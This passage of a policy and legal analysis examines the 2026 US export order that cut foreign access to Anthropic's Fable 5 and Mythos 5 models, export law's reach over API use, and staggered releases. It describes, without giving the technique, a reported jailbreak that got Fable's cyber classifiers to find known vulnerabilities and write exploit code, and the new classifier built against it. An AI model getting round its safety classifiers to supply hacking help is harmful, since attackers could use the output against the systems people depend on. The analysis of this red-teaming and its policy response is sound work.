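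The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. From that Friday evening, an engineer on a work visa could not lawfully use or work on the models without a licence, even if she had helped train them. Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements how many staff were affected. The company trained a new safeguard for Fable during the shutdown, and those staff presumably did not help.

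### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and previously the administration's "AI czar", gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks also said in the post that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

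Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. In a more detailed account on 30 June, Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model. It also reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable.

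Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and broadly agreed with Anthropic. According to Kahn, she found the jailbreak easy to use, but thought its results were what defenders need when they repair their own software. It did not unlock the model's most dangerous ability, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into a complete attack. She also thought nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw without making the model worse for defence. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claims for Mythos 5.

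The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether Amazon's result was dangerous in itself. Anthropic ran its own tests, but it named the models that reproduced the result, while the administration's public case rested mainly on Sacks's description. However, the administration may have had a different danger in mind. Nolan reports that an official told Axios no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. If a model is that capable, even a harmless leak is a reason to worry that the next one could be harmful.

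Anthropic concedes that someone will probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, although thousands of hours of testing had not turned one up. Its strategy was to make such a jailbreak hard to find and to shut down any attack quickly. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, hardly any developer could release anything, since every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. That is a good objection to a rule for all models, but a weaker one to a rule for only the one or two models most capable of hacking, which is roughly what the official described.

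### What remains unverified

Reports conflict on whether the government had agreed to the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government and received its approval (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But an administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Different agencies may have given different answers, or the official may have meant a request made after 9 June.

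It is also unclear how seriously Anthropic took the warning. Anthropic's side says the company had no previous notice of a national security threat, but White House officials told Politico they spent hours asking it to cooperate. A critical commentary in Lawfare accepts the officials' version and says Anthropic "blew them off". Nobody has published a record of the calls.

The claim with the least support is that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor reported, from unnamed sources, that the government suspected this, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. It is also unclear why Amazon was testing Fable. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, and Amazon would not discuss the matter.

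The government's reasons varied too. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, though Bloomberg noted that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Sacks described a flaw that Anthropic could patch. The official who spoke to Axios on the first night said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. A patch to Fable would have met Sacks's condition but not the official's, so Anthropic could not be sure what would end the shutdown.

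Some observers suspected that the real motive for the order was an older quarrel. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for its contractors after the company, which objected to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, refused terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic challenged the designation in court. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. Sacks denied any connection to the quarrel. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model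 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Retaliation alone would not explain that request. Still, Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after a general release, while OpenAI received only a request before one. Bad relations may well have made Anthropic's treatment harsher without being the reason the government acted.

### What customers lost and what they kept

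Customers who bought Fable through other companies lost access too. GitHub (2026) had added it to Copilot, its programming assistant, for individual and business subscribers, and Amazon and Microsoft offered it through their cloud services. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), all of these channels lost the model at once and sessions in progress began to fail. Even a customer that had a contract with Microsoft and had never dealt with Anthropic was using a model that Anthropic had to withdraw. Anthropic restored Fable on its own channels first, on 1 July, and promised to restore it on the cloud services "as quickly as possible".

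All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, which made the withdrawal much less disruptive. The Paris bank from section 1, for example, wanted to find security holes in its payment software. Fable's classifiers blocked requests to find vulnerabilities, even for defence, and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. For that task, the bank would have had much the same service on Saturday as on Thursday, but it would have lost Fable for everything else, such as writing new code. The customers who lost hacking ability were the Glasswing partners, who had Mythos 5 so that they could find weaknesses before attackers did.

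Legion reported the most serious harm. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, claiming that it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its development and that the damage was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Lawsuits are written to persuade, and it is a little hard to believe that the company's survival depended on a model that had been on sale for three days. Legion's better argument was that when every rival has the newest model, a firm that falls behind for a few weeks may not catch up. But its American rivals had lost Fable too, which weakens that argument.

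Little of the harm has been quantified. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable, but Nolan's report does not include how many there were or what happened to them. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, judged the immediate impact limited because the model had been live for only three days. This seems right for most organisations, which rarely rebuild an important system around a new model that quickly. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but this probably counts everyone who could have selected Fable rather than those who relied on it. The shutdown lasted about 18 days, and it would have done far more damage if the order had come a year after release.

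Customers had no obvious way to recover their losses. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, points out that the government imposed and lifted the controls through letters to Anthropic alone, without notifying or hearing from customers. Many contracts give credits for a short technical outage, and a very long outage may let the customer terminate, but this 18-day interruption fell in between. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case produced no ruling that later customers could use.

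### Reactions in Europe and at the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. AI was already on the agenda. Canada's prime minister had blamed overreliance on certain models the day before the summit, and several allies wanted to know whether the United States meant to keep its best models for itself.

French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models but criticised the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He said he had pleaded forcefully with the United States not to keep advanced AI to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to them could be turned on and off like a light switch. He also promised more money for the French AI industry in case cooperation failed.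 According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), he discussed options with Amodei and explored giving "trusted partners" abroad access to the most advanced models.

The European Commission accepted that powerful AI can justify restrictions but objected to their being applied to Europe. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier as challenging anyone to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". The timing was awkward for Washington's supporters in Brussels, because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. Lutnick's licence requirement treated members of such an alliance like any other country, so a French hospital needed the same licence as a Russian one.

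In France, politicians from the centre and the right drew the same conclusion. The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". The government-backed French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days later, treated the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. In Britain, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat responded by criticising his country for prioritising safety rules over building AI.

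Several of these people had wanted more domestic AI before June, and the order gave them a much better example to cite. Some also had a commercial interest. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 meeting that democracies should make sure they produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. Their reactions are therefore poor evidence of how much harm the shutdown did, although their concern about the risk was justified, since the US government had cut off its allies overnight. Macron's plea had no visible effect on the next American decision, which helped only organisations in the United States.

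### The second letter and the return of access

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, this time to its chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He said the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and he removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he left the restrictions on Fable unchanged and reserved the right to alter the list at any time. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies.

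On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

| User | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer in any country | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| US organisation on the approved list | Fable 5; Mythos 5 if a Glasswing partner | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Glasswing partner abroad | Fable 5; Mythos 5 if already admitted | Neither | Neither | Fable 5; Mythos 5 still under discussion on 30 June |
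| Anthropic employee on a work visa | Both | Neither without a licence | Mythos 5 | Both |

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. For four days, an Anthropic engineer from India could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. This sequence makes more sense if the government was choosing between controlling who used a model and controlling what it would answer. A list of known users was enough for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was for everybody, so its safeguards had to satisfy the government instead.

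Anthropic changed those safeguards by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can also spot someone who keeps trying. It says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, and a new one might get through much more often.

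The new classifier blocks more harmless requests, including ordinary coding and debugging work. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block some probably benign requests as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique only bypassed blocks within that margin. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would make Fable less useful to defenders, and to some extent it did. When foreign customers regained access, the product was slightly more restrictive than before.

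Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards on the model that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had ordered off the market. Lutnick, in a post reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said only that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

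Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks so that companies and officials could agree on how serious one was. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability, but it would score high on ease of discovery because the press had already described it.

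In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and tell it about malicious activity. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the specific terms of these commitments are undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but he set no criteria for deciding either. A customer in Paris could use Fable again on 1 July, but it had no more notice of a second order, or protection against one, than it had before the first.

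## Whether export law covers the use of a model over the internet

Anthropic obeyed Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter within five hours, and no court ruled on whether he had the power to send it. At first lawyers had to guess what power he was claiming, because the Commerce Department did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed to the department's authority to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for work that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown later reported that Lutnick had instead relied on two other provisions.

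Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

For either provision to cover the Paris bank, the model must be something export law controls, and answering the bank's questions must count as exporting the model. Lutnick also needed a reason why the risk of Chinese or Russian spies getting the model justified requiring a licence for a French bank.

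### Is a model "technology" or "software"?

Export law distinguishes technology, meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, from software, meaning computer programs. A model has features of both, because its weights are information but can be used only when a program loads and runs them.

Lutnick had good reasons to call the models technology. The deemed-export rule applies to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to the executable form that a computer runs. If Fable 5 were only executable software, Anthropic could have let an Indian engineer in California work on it without a licence. BIS had also advised in 2014 that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export of software.

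BIS had already classified model weights as technology under entry 4E091 of its control list, where the letter E denotes technology. But Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word was there by 1996, so it cannot have been meant to cover chatbots.

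It is harder to say what a model is necessary *for*. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use. The EAR also use "required" where ECRA uses "necessary", and define it narrowly as only the information peculiarly responsible for a product's controlled performance. The recipe for a heat-resistant coating on a controlled turbine blade would qualify, but a general engineering textbook would not, even if every designer of the blade had learned from it. A general-purpose model looks more like the textbook. The government's best answer is probably that a model, unlike a textbook, can write a working attack program on request.

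Export law still fits a model's weights best, as Rozenshtein argues, so the government had a fairly strong case regarding Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who could access the weights.

### What BIS told cloud companies

In the letter, Lutnick treated API access as a "release" of the model. Under the EAR, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in a spoken or written exchange. The Paris bank can only send text to the model and receive text back. It cannot inspect the model.

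BIS had considered similar arrangements three times. In January 2009 it was asked about companies that rent out computing power over the internet (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). It replied that the EAR did not cover the service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The answer would change if the provider sent the customer controlled software, or manuals and advice that were not publicly available. A provider would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile programmes or anyone's chemical or biological weapons.

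BIS added that these providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. By June 2026, when Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, BIS had been telling cloud companies for seventeen years that they had no general duty to check.

In the 2009 case, customers chose which programs to run, and the provider could not see what they were. With an AI service, Anthropic supplies the model and runs filters over the requests. BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, so Lutnick could have argued that a frontier model was a new case.

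That argument is harder to make against the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned an online shop whose customers used finished applications on the provider's server, without downloading them. The customer sent in data, the server processed it, and the results went back. The bank's request fits this description too. BIS found no export of software, even where the user was a foreign government and the application fell under its encryption controls. But it also said that "there may be export of technology in this context". It did not explain the remark, which most likely means that the server's output could itself contain controlled information.

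The January 2011 opinion helps Anthropic less. Export Law Blog explains that it dealt with cloud companies whose foreign technicians might see controlled technology that customers had stored on the companies' machines. BIS said the cloud company was not the exporter of its customers' data, so it made no deemed export when a technician saw that data. Anthropic's engineers work on Anthropic's own technology, so this reasoning does not protect them.

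Cloud companies took the opinions seriously. DeButts (2014) wrote that the last one completed the explanation of how these companies could serve customers abroad without export authorisation. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter at the end of June 2026.

Under the interpretation BIS had published, the bank's ordinary use of Fable 5 was not an export. This is the weakest point in the government's case, because both of Lutnick's legal grounds apply only to exports and transfers. BIS can change its interpretation, however, and an advisory opinion to one company does not bind it permanently.

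### Can the answers be controlled?

The remark in the 2014 opinion suggests a narrower argument. Suppose a user abroad asks a model for a program that breaks into a particular industrial controller, and gets one that works. If the EAR control the export of tools for such attacks, the model's answer may be information required to develop or use them. If it is, Anthropic's server has sent controlled technology out of the country, much as if an employee had emailed it.

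The argument is weaker for information that is already public, which the EAR mostly do not control. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in Amazon's demonstration were already known. If so, a list of them was probably not controlled technology, though new code to exploit one might have been.

It is also unclear who counts as the exporter of a model's answer. In 2009 BIS said that a customer who sends the results of its computing abroad gets the main benefit from the export, and that the company providing the computing service is generally not the exporter. Anthropic could argue the same about answers that its customers request. The government could reply that the customers BIS was discussing processed data with programs they had chosen, while Anthropic's model composes the dangerous text itself.

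Even if the government is right about such answers, they are a tiny fraction of what Fable 5 produces. A control on them would require Anthropic to block attack code, which it was already trying to do with classifiers. Rozenshtein points out that to justify a ban on every foreign user, the government has to show that the classifiers are too unreliable for a narrower control to work. This factual claim is much more plausible for Mythos 5, which had far fewer safeguards, than for Fable 5. The government would also need a reason to worry about foreigners in particular, since an American can misuse the same answer or email it abroad.

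### From military intelligence to every foreign person

Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, including items not on the control list, so Lutnick did not need to rely on the abandoned entry for weights. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave him a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

The section is about military intelligence in particular countries and lets BIS require a licence for "specific" exports, but Lutnick required one for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. According to Just Security, the letters about chip sales to China usually name particular customers who might be involved in weapons work, which is much closer to the normal meaning of "specific".

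The government could defend the wider ban by pointing to the risk of diversion. An officer in Chinese military intelligence might open an account through a shell company in Lyon, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell it from a real French business. BIS made a similar argument in November 2026, when it required licences for chips going to five countries from which it thought they might be diverted. But BIS named those countries in a public rule. If the mere possibility of a disguised customer justified a worldwide ban, the list of countries in section 744.22 would hardly limit BIS.

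Section 4817(b)(1) has no such list, which may be why Lutnick also cited it. It even allows an interim control by notice to a single company. But it applies only to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. In that process, the government has to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would be effective. Anthropic's report that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable would have been highly relevant.

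BIS does not appear to have published a finding that covers Fable 5, Mythos 5 or similar models. The government might argue that it was enough for BIS to ask the public in 2018 for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology. But no such models existed then, so that request is weak support for withdrawing two of them in one evening.

### The bill that would give BIS power over remote access

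Many members of Congress seem to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it already can for exports. The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. But an official summary, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item under US jurisdiction. That definition could also cover a foreign person's use of an AI model hosted on a server in the United States.

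Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS needs new authority to control remote access. WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had pressed for the bill. This suggests that the agency was not sure it already had that authority.

The evidence is not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and courts give little weight to what a later Congress thought an earlier law meant. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) says only that ECRA does not "explicitly" address remote access, which is consistent with ECRA addressing it implicitly.

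Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that in late November 2026 the bill had passed only the House. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless the Senate acts first. The annual defence bill may still achieve part of its purpose. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defence bill. The act has provisions against Chinese firms using advanced chips remotely in data centres abroad. Congress had not yet passed the package, and those provisions concern chips rather than models. If Congress explicitly regulated remote use of chips but not of models, Anthropic's lawyers would have a slightly better argument that export law does not cover use of a model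 through an API.

BIS issued its November rule on rented computing power without waiting for either bill. WilmerHale describes the rule as a significant exception to the 2009 advice, and doubts whether BIS has statutory authority for all of it. The rule helps the government because BIS can no longer be said to regard remote services as outside its reach. But it does little to strengthen the legal case for the June letter. The rule applies to chips that have left the United States, and treats a change in who uses them as a transfer within the foreign country, whereas Fable 5 was running on Anthropic's servers and nobody had exported it. BIS also removed 4E091, the only entry on its control list written for model weights.

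### Kessler's account of the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the June letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, saying that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval for an is-informed letter. An application from Anthropic to serve a single foreign customer could therefore have gone through more review than the decision to cut off all of them.

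Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the reported warning from Amazon's chief executive, which he would not confirm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks". When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing body. Anthropic reported that CAISI later praised Fable's safeguards. That does not prove Kessler wrong, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. But S&P Global does not report him telling the committee what CAISI had concluded before 12 June.

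The government has not published a test for deciding which model its next letter will cover. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, developers can share models with the government before release under a voluntary scheme. Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part, and after what happened in June, developers may reasonably question how voluntary the scheme is.

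### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary or was made without a required step. Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from most of that law, including its provisions for judicial review. A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its legal powers.

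The second claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a BIS blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS had broken a clear and specific command in the statute. Under that standard, a challenger who persuaded a judge that API access is probably not an export might still lose, because the judge could find the meaning of "export" debatable. A challenge based on the requirement that an interagency process first identify an emerging technology looks more promising, because that is a definite step that the government either took or did not take.

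The legal-software company Legion sued the government (No. 1:26-cv-02225), claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind many US sanctions, and asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. Mayer Brown does not list IEEPA among Lutnick's grounds, so Legion may have been trying to prevent the government from turning to it if ECRA failed. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader motive in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, asking what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

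On 7 July, days after news that the government had rescinded the order, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had dropped its suit. This is the latest known step in the case. Rescinding the order did not automatically end the case. The government would probably have argued that there was nothing left to decide, and Legion could have replied that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. US courts sometimes let a case continue when a defendant stops doing something but remains free to start again. But Legion had regained access to the model and had little reason to pay for a test case. A first voluntary dismissal usually leaves the plaintiff free to sue again.

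Anthropic was better placed to force a ruling because the letter was addressed to it. It could, for example, have kept serving foreigners and raised the legal argument as a defence if prosecuted. Few chief executives would risk prosecution to clarify the legal definition of "export", and Anthropic negotiated instead.

### What the answers would mean abroad

A court could accept part of the government's argument and reject the rest. The table shows what that would mean for a customer such as the Paris bank.

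| If a court decided that… | A foreign API customer… |
|---|---|
| Weights are controlled technology, but API use is not an export | Keeps its access, though the developer may lose foreign engineers |
| Some outputs are controlled technology | Keeps most of the service but gets more refusals on security questions |
| Export law covers API use, but section 744.22(b) allows only targeted bans | Keeps its access if it can show who it is and who owns it |
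| Export law covers all API use, and BIS can restrict every foreign person | Can lose any American model as soon as the provider gets a letter |

Mayer Brown warns that BIS could also use the reasoning behind the last answer against cloud products other than chatbots, especially security tools that find software vulnerabilities.

On the public evidence, the government's case gets weaker from the top of the table to the bottom. This should give the bank little reassurance, because an order with a doubtful legal basis is still effective for as long as the provider obeys it. Anthropic withdrew Fable in an evening, and eighteen days later there was still no ruling. A foreign customer that went to court itself would also have fewer arguments than Legion, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

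### Proposals for licensing by statute

Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace one-off letters with a licensing framework that has meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic, which received the letter, wants something similar. Days before it received the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, and asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company repeated the main points on 12 June, when it called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

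Just Security makes a practical case for such a law, arguing that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private directives when a model worries it. The opposing worry is that the process would be too slow, since a government that believes a released model can break into banks will not want to spend months on public comments. Any workable statute would therefore probably need an emergency power, and people would then argue about how long an emergency order could last and who could review it.

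BIS could make the rules clearer without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control under classification 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, once it knows which technical features of a model concern it. Developers would then at least know the threshold for control.

Congress has made little progress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set national safety standards, to add more incident reporting and some audits. The details may change substantially because Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

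These proposals mostly address whether a model is safe enough to release, which matters as much to American users as to French ones. They barely address foreign customers who already depend on a model. The Remote Access Security Act deals with foreigners directly, but it could leave the Paris bank worse off. Today the bank's provider can argue that BIS has no power over API access. If Congress passed the bill with its broad definition, the provider would largely lose that argument, and the bank would have to rely on whatever limits Congress wrote into the new power.

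## Release to approved customers: Mythos, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can keep a new model from most foreign customers without any export order by choosing who gets it first. The Paris bank then keeps everything it already had, but it gets the new model weeks or months after its rivals, or never, and has no order to challenge in court. Anthropic released a model this way on its own initiative in April 2026. By the end of June, the US government was helping to decide who got OpenAI's new model.

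### Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its new model, Mythos Preview, generally available. It gave the model to eleven named partners so that they could search their own software for security holes. The partners, all headquartered in the United States, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic chose organisations that build or maintain critical software and offered up to $100 million of free use.

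Some accounts confuse Mythos Preview, the April model, with Mythos 5, which came out in June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June covered Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, so a foreign partner could apparently keep using Mythos Preview after losing access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the security flaws the model had found in a few weeks of testing. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also chained several flaws in Linux together to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

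The first expansion that Anthropic described as international came on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, without naming them, about 150 new organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A single hospital in Lyon would almost certainly not meet that standard, though a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals might. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, but did not say that officials had approved the organisations chosen.

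### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of that expansion. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review of new models. The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days, and the developer and the government would together choose the first outside users. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

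Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although press summaries usually describe them as coming before public release. The government would therefore get access first, the partners second and everyone else third. The order doesn't limit how long access may remain restricted to the government and partners.

The order imposes no restrictions on a model that testing finds dangerous. If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations, the model would become a covered frontier model, but its developer could still release it. The clause on licensing only prevents officials from citing its section of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, although journalists have described the order as a ban on mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already had, and ten days after the order the Commerce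 Department used one of them against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that officials left off a list of partners could not sue under it.

The order was written with American partners in mind, though it does not exclude foreign ones. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help bring cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, to agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities".

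### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty customers

The agencies had not finished the review process when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. However, an official said that the government had tried to get Anthropic to hold back Fable 5, which, if true, would make the OpenAI request at least the second.

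The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government had asked for the staggered release. The preview began on 26 June, the same day Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Quartz (2026), 20 partners would get access, some through Amazon's cloud service.

Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But in a memo quoted by The Decoder, Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe a process in which OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. These accounts are consistent if OpenAI proposed the customers and officials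 could object to them, which would amount to a veto even though nobody called it one.

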